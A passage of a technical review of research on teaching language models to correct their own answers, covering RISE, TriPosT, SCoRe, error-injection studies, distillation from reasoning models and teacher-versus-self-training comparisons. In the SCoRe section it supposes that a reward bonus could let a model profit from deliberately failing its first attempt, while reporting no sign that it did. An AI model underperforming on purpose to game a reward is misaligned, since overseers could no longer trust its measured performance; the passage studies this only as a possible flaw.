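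The trained student did correct some of its mistakes. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first half and 25% more in the second. The student first gave the second half 8 points, for a total of 12, then recalculated it as 5 and gave the correct total of 9. In another problem, where the correct answer was 25, the student answered 25, 25, 35, 25 and 25, although it was told each time that it was wrong. The vote discarded the 35. For the student trained for one round, the share of correct answers on the test set that became wrong at the next attempt fell from 12.3% early in the conversation to 3.9% late in it.

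RISE's training conversations stop at the first correct answer, so the student is not trained to keep a correct answer. Qu and colleagues added another turn to the successful conversations. Accuracy over five connected attempts fell from 50.7% to 46.2% when the extra turn repeated the same correct answer, but stayed about the same, at 51.1%, when it gave a different correct answer. They suspect that the student learned a misleading pattern from the duplicated text.

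In another test, an answer checker ended the conversation at the first correct answer. The student with two rounds of RISE solved 68.4% of GSM8K problems within five connected attempts, and the correct-only control solved 43.6%. RISE's connected attempts also beat its own pass@k for the same number of attempts. This comparison is less useful as evidence of correction, because the student now gets a retry message only after a wrong answer. It can benefit from that message by avoiding its earlier answers, without finding the mistakes in them.

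Qu and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts help because they give the student more text to compute with before it gives its final answer. On 256 problems, the RISE student gave the reference answer a higher probability after its earlier attempts than a conventionally trained student gave it directly after the problem. Qu and colleagues expect no such benefit on questions of fact, where the student has either learned the answer or has not. Five connected attempts also solved some problems that far more independent first attempts had missed. Some of those successes could be luck, like the problems that untrained Qwen3-8B solved only when researchers tested it a second time.

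The habit of revising carried over unevenly to new problems. A student trained on MATH improved from 19.3% to 32.6% over five connected attempts on GSM8K, while one trained on GSM8K improved only from 4.3% to 4.4% on MATH. These tests did not include a vote over independent attempts, so some of the gain on GSM8K may come from voting. Two tests on Python programming did include such a vote. One round of RISE gave 34.0% with connected attempts and 32.0% with independent ones on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and 7.8% and 7.0% on CoNaLa.

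### Replacing the teacher with the student

The control doesn't show whether RISE could work without the teacher. The best evidence on that comes from Mistral-7B, which was trained on GSM8K for one round of each version, with and without the teacher.

| Training of Mistral-7B | First attempt | Five independent | Five connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 49.4 | 39.0 |
| RISE with self-generated answers | 36.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 |
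| RISE with teacher answers | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 |

The 59.2% comes from the version of RISE that uses a teacher's answers. It is easy to mistake for a self-improvement result because the paper's title and much of its language are about self-improvement. Qu and colleagues report the runs on self-generated answers separately, and on their project page they describe RISE as using a teacher's answer as supervision.

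Trained on its own answers, Mistral-7B reached 39.5% on connected attempts, half a point above the untrained model's 39.0%. The paper reports a 6.6-point improvement over five turns for this version, both in the table and in the introduction. But the table gives a first-attempt accuracy of 36.8%, which makes the improvement 2.7 points. A 6.6-point gain would require a first-attempt accuracy of 32.9%. Whichever figure is wrong, training barely changed the final accuracy.

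The self-generated version improved first attempts slightly more than the teacher version, but its score from voting over independent attempts fell by 5.0 points. This is consistent with sharpening, since voting helps less when a student's answers are more alike.

With the same training loop, using a teacher added 19.7 points on connected attempts. The teacher probably helped in two ways, which the experiment does not separate. Its answers may have been better examples, and it could also correct more of the student's failures, because the self-generated version has no correct answer to train on when all 16 of the student's answers are wrong.

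One round may also be too little for self-generated answers. Qu and colleagues expected this version to need several rounds, since the student first has to become as good as the best of its own 16 samples, but they did not have the computing power to try. Llama-3-8B, a later and stronger Meta model, improved much more after a single round, rising from 45.3% to 65.6% on first attempts and from 52.5% to 73.8% on connected ones. Most of this improvement came from better first answers, since the gain over five turns grew only from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Its connected attempts still scored 6.9 points below its independent ones, which reached 80.7%, whereas connected attempts had the advantage in the teacher version.

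The main results cover only two of the four combinations of answers and procedure for each student. Llama2-7B was trained on the teacher's answers, once with RISE and once with plain SFT. Mistral-7B was trained with RISE, once on the teacher's answers and once on its own. Together, these results suggest that neither the teacher's answers nor the loop helped much on connected attempts without the other, but this conclusion combines results from two models that may respond differently. No student was trained with plain SFT on its own correct answers, so there is no estimate of what the loop adds without a teacher.

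### What the control changed

Qu and colleagues changed at least four things in moving from RISE to plain SFT. They removed the failed attempts that preceded the teacher's answers, replaced the weighted loss with the ordinary one, stopped training on the student's own answers, and trained once instead of in rounds. The boost also complicates the comparison, because it took Llama2-7B to 32.9% on first attempts, 5.5 points above the correct-only control. More than half of RISE's 9.9-point lead on first attempts was therefore in place before the loop began.

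The number of rounds explains little of RISE's lead over the control. After one round, RISE scored 50.7% on connected attempts, which was 16.7 points above the control and 4.3 points below its own score after two rounds.

Qu and colleagues tested the other differences in separate ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time:

- Teacher answers that followed failed attempts led to better accuracy after five turns than teacher answers placed directly after the problem.
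- The weighted loss outperformed the ordinary one, with the benefit appearing on later attempts.
- Training on all the conversations outperformed training on only the successful ones, although the filtered set was also smaller.
- Data built on the student's own attempts outperformed data from the expert alone.

Every part of the method seems to have helped. The second and third results also count against keeping only the correct answers, as a correct-only control does, because they suggest that the student learned something from the wrong ones. But each result again comes from a single run.

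A conversation format is not enough by itself to teach correction. The boost consisted of plain SFT on complete conversations from a capable model, and afterwards Llama2-7B's connected attempts were still 6.2 points behind its independent ones, not much better than the control's 8.2. (The conference version lists 26.5% for the boosted model in one table and 39.2% in the others. The lower figure is identical to its score under a different prompting method, so it is probably a copying error.)

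Qu and colleagues give two reasons why such conversations fail. First, the conversations contain the teacher's mistakes, which may have little in common with the student's. Second, capable models are often poor at correcting themselves, so their revisions are not good examples. For example, GPT-3.5 improved from 66.4% to 71.0% over five connected attempts, but would have reached 80.6% with five independent ones.

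An experiment that swapped the two models' mistakes helps decide between these reasons. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on the conversations from one round of RISE on Llama2-7B, in which Llama2-7B had failed and the teacher had answered. They also did the reverse.

| Student | Whose attempts it trained on | First attempt | Five independent | Five connected | Lead of connected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
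| Llama2-7B | Its own | 35.6 | 49.7 | 50.7 | +1.0 |
| Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B's | 27.1 | 40.1 | 45.2 | +5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Its own | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 | +8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B's | 38.2 | 55.4 | 62.7 | +7.3 |

Mistral-7B did better on every accuracy measure when trained on Llama2-7B's mistakes than on its own. Llama2-7B did worse when trained on Mistral-7B's mistakes, and Qu and colleagues conclude that a weak model struggles to learn from a stronger model's errors. However, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell as much on first and independent attempts as on connected ones, and its connected attempts had a larger lead with Mistral-7B's mistakes (5.1 points) than with its own (1.0). Neither student needed its own mistakes to learn to improve over turns.

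This fits poorly with an explanation based on compounding error, the idea behind DAgger, which says that a student benefits from guidance in the situations it reaches itself. The explanation could still hold if two small models fail at school mathematics in similar ways, so that each model's mistakes are nearly as relevant to the other as its own. A simpler explanation for the weak boost is that the revisions were poor. In RISE, by contrast, the correction after a failed attempt was the best of five and usually right.

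The swapped data also provide a closer comparison for the control, because neither run used Llama2-7B's own mistakes or a second round of RISE. On first attempts, Llama2-7B scored 27.1% after training on Mistral-7B's conversations and 27.4% after plain SFT on correct teacher answers. With connected attempts, the scores were 45.2% and 34.0%. Most of that 11.2-point difference probably comes from the failed attempts before the teacher's answers, the weighted loss, or both. Part of it could come from the answers themselves, since the teacher wrote them in reply to a different model's failures.

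If the failed attempts are responsible for the result, calling it an effect of the training procedure is slightly misleading, because failed attempts are text that a developer can store with the corrections and reuse. The control kept the teacher's answers but discarded the text around them, so it changed both the data and the procedure. A stricter control would use plain SFT on the whole conversations and compute the loss only on the teacher's correct answers. Mistral-7B's 62.7% suggests that such conversations can be useful to a student that didn't help produce them.

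## Whether demonstrations can teach a model to correct itself

In the RISE control, plain SFT on a teacher's answers did not teach Llama2-7B to improve over several attempts. Two other studies from 2023 and 2024 also found that imitation did not teach self-correction, for different reasons. Later results are mixed, partly because researchers have measured three different abilities. The first is noticing and fixing an error while still writing a response. The second is improving a finished answer when asked to try again. The third is acquiring habits, such as checking one's work, that bring little benefit at first but make later reinforcement learning more effective. Demonstrations could teach any one of these without the others.

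### Learning from a larger model's mistakes

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, tried to teach LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, to criticise and revise its own answers. The teacher was Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. In the simplest version, Codex attempted each problem, wrote feedback on its attempt and then revised the attempt. LLaMA-7B trained on these records.

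Their alternative, TriPosT, begins with the student's attempts:

1. The student attempts a problem.
2. A large model or a script finds the first wrong step and writes feedback on it.
3. Codex rewrites the solution from that step onwards and leaves the earlier steps alone.
4. The student trains on the revisions that reached the right answer, mixed with worked solutions and with its own attempts that were right the first time.

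The researchers ran this cycle three times and compared the methods on four reasoning tasks. Every student had already trained on worked solutions. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Task | Worked solutions only | Codex's demonstrations | TriPosT, one round | TriPosT, three rounds | TriPosT-auto, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 16.8 | 11.7 | 17.2 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
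| Word sorting | 28.5 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Date understanding | 29.9 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 37.0 | 68.8 |
| Logical deduction | 45.8 | 41.7 | 46.5 | 48.4 | 57.0 |

Codex's demonstrations made the student worse on all four tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the mistakes in the demonstrations, which were not the student's own. For example, LLaMA-7B often miscopied numbers, while Codex was more likely to forget to switch a sign when it added brackets. The RISE experiment that swapped two models' mistakes does not contradict this explanation, since both of those models were small.

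However, the results are weak evidence that TriPosT taught correction. After one round, the student trained with TriPosT scored 2.6 to 9.0 points higher than the one trained on Codex's demonstrations, but it never tried to revise an answer on arithmetic or date understanding. Its lead on those tasks must have come from better first answers. After three rounds, the student revised its answer on 4% to 23% of problems, depending on the task.

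TriPosT-auto is stronger evidence against correction as the source of the gains. The main version fixed the share of revisions in the training data at 43%. TriPosT-auto trained on everything the student produced, which generally included more correct first attempts. Its student almost never revised, yet scored higher on every task. The extra correct attempts make it resemble self-training with an answer checker, which may explain much of its gain. Yu and colleagues suggest that writing useful feedback and a matching revision is harder to learn than answering correctly the first time.

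They also varied the share of revisions. With 70% revisions, the student revised its answer on 59% of logical deduction problems and solved 45.6% overall. With 20%, it revised almost none of its answers and solved 52.6%. The student had learned to revise, but this did not make it more accurate.

### Learning from its own corrections

A student could train on its own mistakes instead of a larger model's. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and no stronger model. The model answered a problem from MATH, then received a message that there might be an error, with an instruction to correct any it found. Unlike in RISE, the student had to determine for itself whether its answer needed changing.

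The researchers built two sets of training data from the model's responses. One contained only cases in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. The other paired wrong answers with right ones to create artificial corrections. They then made a second version of each set by adding examples in which both answers were right. The table shows results on 500 test problems, in percent, including those for SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method.

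| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| SFT on successful corrections and right–right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SFT on artificial corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SFT on artificial corrections and right–right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
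| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The untrained model scored 11.2 points lower on its second attempt because it changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. SFT on successful corrections did not help, probably because none of the examples showed a right answer being left unchanged. Adding such examples prevented most of the damage but also reduced the number of corrections, in one case to zero. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for when a student gives the best first answer it can and then barely changes it. The best of the four SFT students fixed 27 wrong answers and spoiled 18 right ones, a difference that could be due to chance, while SCoRe's student fixed 29 and spoiled 7.

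They also found that as SFT on artificial corrections continued, the student became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts written by the original model, but worse at correcting its own. In programming tests, a student trained with SFT repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as the 60.6% repaired by the student trained with SCoRe. But when the students revised their own programs, the SFT student's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe student's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. Training changes which mistakes a student makes, so even a stored set of its own mistakes becomes outdated.

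Fresh attempts did not solve the problem by themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved both answers together, and the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a student can do as well by answering correctly and changing nothing as by learning to correct. SCoRe discourages this in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises changes to the first, which keeps the original model's mistakes available for practice. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second,

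$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, a second attempt earns 3 for fixing an error and −2 for spoiling a right answer. Taken literally, any $\alpha$ above 1 makes a wrong answer followed by a right one worth more than two right answers, so the student could profit from failing on purpose. There is no sign that it did, since its first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with the bonus and without it.

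Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because a second attempt now raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, so the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. SCoRe's student also had fewer wrong answers left to fix, and the share it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

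Correcting an answer still helped more than making another independent attempt. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 to correct the other half raised it by 10.5 points.

The study does not show whether a stronger model's corrections could have taught the same skill, because no student in it had a teacher.

### Errors in the middle of a response

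A student model that corrects itself within a response has to notice its error without being prompted. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) used a program to write demonstrations of self-correction. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, the program inserted one to four false steps, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. The loss excluded the false steps, so the training taught the students to notice and correct errors but not to make them.

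In the tests, students continued partial solutions that ended in an error. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B flagged 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural errors, which came from a copy of the model trained on correct solutions alone. On multiplication, Gemma 3 1B flagged 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen flagged 78% of natural errors on multiplication but fixed only 40%. Students that flagged an error without fixing it nearly always repeated the wrong step.

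The inserted errors resembled natural ones. For each model, more than 95% of a sample of natural multiplication errors exactly matched one of 10,000 inserted errors. A likely explanation is that an inserted error is usually a step the student would not have written at that point, so the student can detect it as improbable. A natural error is the step that was most probable for a similar model, and repeating the calculation tends to give the same result. If so, Yu and colleagues' diagnosis needs refining, because demonstrations would have to contain the mistakes the student makes on that particular problem, not just mistakes of the same general kind.

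In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that a small amount of SFT can help models correct inserted errors. The benchmark places the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which accuracy falls when the error is in the model's response instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% over 14 models, equivalent to accuracy falling from 80% to 28.4%. SFT on 5,306 examples containing corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced it by 89.3%.

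The models could therefore already fix many of these errors and needed only a cue, which is simple to teach with demonstrations. But Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that success on inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so a missing cue explains just a small part of their failures on natural errors.

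Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, built demonstrations from the student's own errors. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, marked an error in each failed solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the student then wrote the correction using that instruction and a worked solution. With more training on these corrections, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters became better at predicting unseen corrections. But when they continued from an error themselves, they reached the right answer less often than students trained only by on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the student that can see the worked solution scores the student's responses.

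Training on corrections alone also lowered accuracy compared with no training on five sets of competition problems, by 7.25 points for the smaller student and 2.42 for the larger. The recovery test was a small pilot, with 25 held-out questions for one student and 20 for the other. The untrained models already solved 86–92% of these questions, which left little room for improvement.

### Reflection in students of reasoning models

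Many developers now distil from reasoning models, which write long solutions that often include second thoughts. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in training examples. The median was zero in four collections of ordinary responses and 170 in OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning traces. Students pick up this vocabulary. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student's word choice closely resembled that of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, including its human-sounding phrases and logical connectors.

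In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined whether reflection changes a model's answers. They analysed 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, four of them trained by distillation, and compared each possible answer in a response with the next. More than 90% of the reflections between answers left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

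They then trained two students, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on traces they had cut off after one to six possible answers. Every training set had the same number of tokens and contained only correct solutions. Students trained on six answers per trace scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

A second experiment varied how often the traces contained a real correction. For each of about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had one trace in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and another in which it only confirmed a right one. The table gives the chance that a student's next answer was right when its current one was wrong.

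| Share of traces with a correction | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Showing the students more corrections did not make them better at correcting themselves. This is the most direct evidence that imitation teaches the form of reflection without the skill, but it has two limitations. The measure starts at the first complete answer, so it misses any errors a student fixes before then, and those fixes could explain some of the improvement in first answers. The corrections were also of Qwen3-8B's mistakes, and a student might learn more from corrections of its own mistakes.

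Other measurements seem to show more correction in distilled students. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), reasoning changed the initial answer of distilled models in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for full reasoning models, and it often replaced a wrong answer with a right one. But the distilled models also started out much less certain, and replacing an uncertain guess with a worked answer is closer to solving the problem than to correcting a mistake. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) found that two students of DeepSeek-R1 reflected more often than other models and were more accurate when they did, though no model's accuracy in that test exceeded 10%.

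SFT on demonstrations can make a model's responses longer while making it backtrack less. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), it increased the average response length from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens but reduced backtracking from 31.4 to 19.9 times in a typical failed attempt and from 12.9 to 10.4 times in a successful one. Reinforcement learning left the overall rate of backtracking about the same but shifted it towards problems the model could solve.

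There is less evidence on whether these students can correct a finished answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) asked two models to retry, and both became less accurate. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The paper treats this model as a test of reinforcement learning, although it was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's internal activity contained some information about whether its reasoning was going wrong, but using that information to steer the model did not lead it to a correct solution.

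Training on text about mistakes can help a model even if it does not teach the model to correct itself. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, had Qwen3.5-4B attempt software tasks and then explain what had gone right or wrong. They trained it only on these explanations, with no teacher. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, although it wrote no explanation during the test. As in Kang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit appeared in the model's initial attempts.

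### Preparing a student for reinforcement learning

The best results for demonstrations come from studies that use them to prepare a model for further training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen had often checked results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama had rarely done either.

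The researchers then gave Llama a short round of SFT on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Several controls help to identify the cause:

- Llama improved just as much when all of Claude's solutions were wrong, provided that they displayed the same habits.
- Solutions with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30–35%. Longer responses were therefore not enough.
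- Llama also matched Qwen after further training on mathematical web pages rich in these habits, but not after training on pages with few of them. Qwen-2.5-32B had rewritten both sets of pages in the same format, so the difference did not come from having a stronger model as the author.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally. When the demonstrations included all four habits under study, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking but reduced setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The demonstrations supplied the habits, and reinforcement learning selected the ones that worked on this game. Demonstrations with wrong solutions could work as well as those with right ones because reinforcement learning later rewarded correct answers.

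A search program can write the examples instead of a stronger model. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated most of their examples with a program that took a set number of wrong turns before it found the solution. After SFT on the examples and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.7% on Countdown when the examples had one wrong turn, 38.9% when they had none and 32.4% when they had three. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.8% with no wrong turns and 32.1% with five. On the easiest task, a puzzle about transforming rows of cells, examples without wrong turns were best for all three models. Training was sometimes unstable. On Sudoku, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% with five wrong turns but zero with either one or ten.

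How the examples are constructed can matter too. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) also needed SFT before reinforcement learning, because its base models hardly ever backtracked meaningfully. The models easily learned examples that returned to a promising earlier step, but examples that joined an arbitrary wrong solution to a right one were harder to learn.

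These studies measured final accuracy and, in some cases, how often a model backtracked, but not how many of its own errors it fixed. Kang and colleagues measured this for two models that had gone through reinforcement learning after SFT on reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The tasks may explain part of the contrast. A Countdown player can see at once that a total is too high and try another combination, but a wrong answer to a competition problem is often harder to recognize.

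## Keeping the training and changing who wrote the examples

The opposite of the RISE control, which changed how the student was trained on the teacher's answers, is to keep the training the same and change who wrote the examples. The teacher's examples should have the largest advantage over the student's own on problems the student rarely solves, because self-training can use a problem only after the student has solved it correctly.

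### A matched comparison

Xu and colleagues ran this control on Qwen3-8B, with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. Each of the three rounds used 256 mathematics problems and at most one solution to each. In one version the teacher wrote four solutions to each problem, and in another Qwen3-8B did. In both, the researchers used the answer key to pick a correct one. In a third version, Qwen3-8B wrote eight solutions, and the researchers kept one that agreed with its most common answer, without using the key.

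The trained models then made 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The table gives the average percentage of correct attempts. Rows with the same source are repeated runs with different random seeds.

| Author of the examples | Selected by | Examples in first round | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Most common answer | 250 | 18.0 | 21.3 | +3.3 |
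| Qwen3-8B | Most common answer | 251 | 17.8 | 16.3 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Most common answer | 251 | 17.9 | 18.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 220 | 17.7 | 19.5 | +1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Answer key | 247 | 18.0 | 31.0 | +13.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Answer key | 248 | 17.7 | 32.4 | +14.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Answer key | 246 | 17.7 | 33.5 | +15.8 |

The teacher's examples raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, while the student's own examples changed it by −1.5 to +3.3 points. The fairest comparison is between the two sources that used the answer key, because the model's most common answer was wrong for about a fifth of the problems. Self-training with the key was run only once, but its gain of 1.8 points was far below the gains in all three runs with the teacher.

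Even this comparison changes more than who wrote the examples. The teacher solved more of the training problems, so its student trained on roughly 30 to 40 extra problems per round, probably some of the hardest. The teacher's solutions also seem to have been longer, since its students began to write much longer answers. The researchers matched the number of examples, but SFT on the teacher's solutions probably still involved more text. These differences probably don't explain a gap of more than 11 points, but the measured effect of the teacher's examples may include their influence.

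The longer answers also affected the test scores. Xu and colleagues stopped each attempt at 8,192 tokens and counted an unfinished attempt as wrong. Students of gpt-oss-120b ran out of tokens in 36–46% of attempts, compared with 4–15% for self-trained students, so the table understates the teacher's benefit.

On a different test, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the benefit disappeared. The test consisted of 1,163 problems from MATH that the untrained model solved about half the time. Accuracy with the teacher's examples rose from 55.0% to 61.0% after one round, then fell to 54.6% after three. Among attempts that finished within the limit, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5% with the teacher's examples and from 65.5% to 70.2% with self-training using the answer key. That comparison may overstate the benefit of the teacher's examples, because easier problems need shorter answers and are more likely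 to be finished.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. On the same 1,163 problems, self-training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.6 points. The model went from usually failing to usually succeeding on 149 problems, but the reverse happened on 106. Repeated tests of an untrained model typically produced about 10 such gains and 8 such losses.

### Separating new successes from luck

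To test whether training lets a model solve new problems, researchers often take the problems that the base model never solved in $k$ attempts and measure the share that the trained model solves at least once, called the expansion rate. When Xu and colleagues retested the untrained Qwen3-8B, it solved seven of 25 such problems by chance, which gives an expansion rate of 28%.

The statistic produces false gains because it applies a different standard to each set of attempts. A problem counts as unsolved if the first 128 attempts all fail, and as newly solved if at least one of the next 128 succeeds. Suppose the model's true success rate on a problem is 1% in both sets. The first 128 attempts will all fail 28% of the time, and at least one of the next 128 will succeed 72% of the time, so the problem will appear newly solved in about 20% of comparisons.

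Every training run began with a test of the untrained model, so the researchers had eleven such tests. Treating one test as "before" and another as "after" gives 110 possible pairs. Across these pairs, the expansion rate averaged 17.6% and the highest was 36.4%. Self-training produced rates between 17% and 36%, within the range for a model that never trained. The teacher's students had rates of 55–67%, clearly above that range.

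Requiring two successes instead of one would have removed all seven false gains from the original comparison, since each came from a single correct answer. But over the 110 pairs, the untrained model's expansion rate was still 5.8% under that rule. It came close to zero only when five successes were required, which would also discard many real gains.

Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the expansion rate with a test of each problem. They pooled the eleven tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and asked whether the trained model's success rate was too high to be a coincidence. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice in 128 attempts. If training made no difference, the two successes could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 attempts. The chance that both fell in the last 128 is

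$$\frac{128}{1536} \times \frac{127}{1535} \approx 0.007.$$

The chance for a single success is 128/1536, or about 8%, which is too high to count as evidence. The researchers also adjusted for testing 60 problems at once. As a check, they treated each of the eleven untrained tests in turn as though it came from a trained model, and found no improvements.

The next table shows how many problems improved by this standard, grouped by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 attempts. Where there were three runs, it gives all three results.

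| Source of the examples | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12 problems) | Solved more often (38 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, most common answer | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Own, answer key | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 22 problems that the model had solved at most five times, the teacher's examples improved results on 8 to 11 per run, while self-training improved results on 0 to 2. The teacher's larger overall gain does not fully explain this difference. In a statistical model that accounted for the overall gain, the teacher's examples multiplied the odds of success on these problems by a further factor of nearly seven, while self-training on the most common answer had no clear additional effect.

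The evidence is weaker for the ten problems that the base model had never solved. Across all runs, training on the teacher's examples improved results on five of them and self-training improved results on two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Xu and colleagues showed that a teacher helps with problems a student rarely solves, but it would take many more problems like these ten to establish whether a teacher also helps with problems the student cannot solve at all.

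The training was also light, with about 270 updates to a small set of added weights, so longer self-training might achieve more. All the comparisons used one model. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching the model's most common one, but on AIME the model collapsed into endless repetition in all three runs. Evidence on RLVR has to come from other studies.

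### Pass@k before and after RLVR

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR-trained version at 128 attempts.

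The researchers also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
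| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, as sharpening predicts.

A base model could reach a high pass@256 by guessing, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and, after removing problems that were easy to guess, for five of six on AIME 2024. The programming results showed the same pattern as the mathematics results, and a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

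RLVR also makes a model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@k. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling randomness until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap.

Their broader claim is that RLVR creates no reasoning that the base model lacked. Given many attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and the RLVR model solved 19, all among those 23. But two models can reach the same answer by different methods, so the researchers also measured how probable the RLVR model's responses were under the base model. They were about as probable as the base model's more typical responses. This check covered only two problems, with 16 responses to each, which is weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning.

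By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a student of DeepSeek-R1, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns. Their comparison cannot show whether the data or the procedure made the difference, because the distilled model and the RLVR model were trained with different procedures and on different data, in very different amounts.

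### Storing the gain from RLVR in examples

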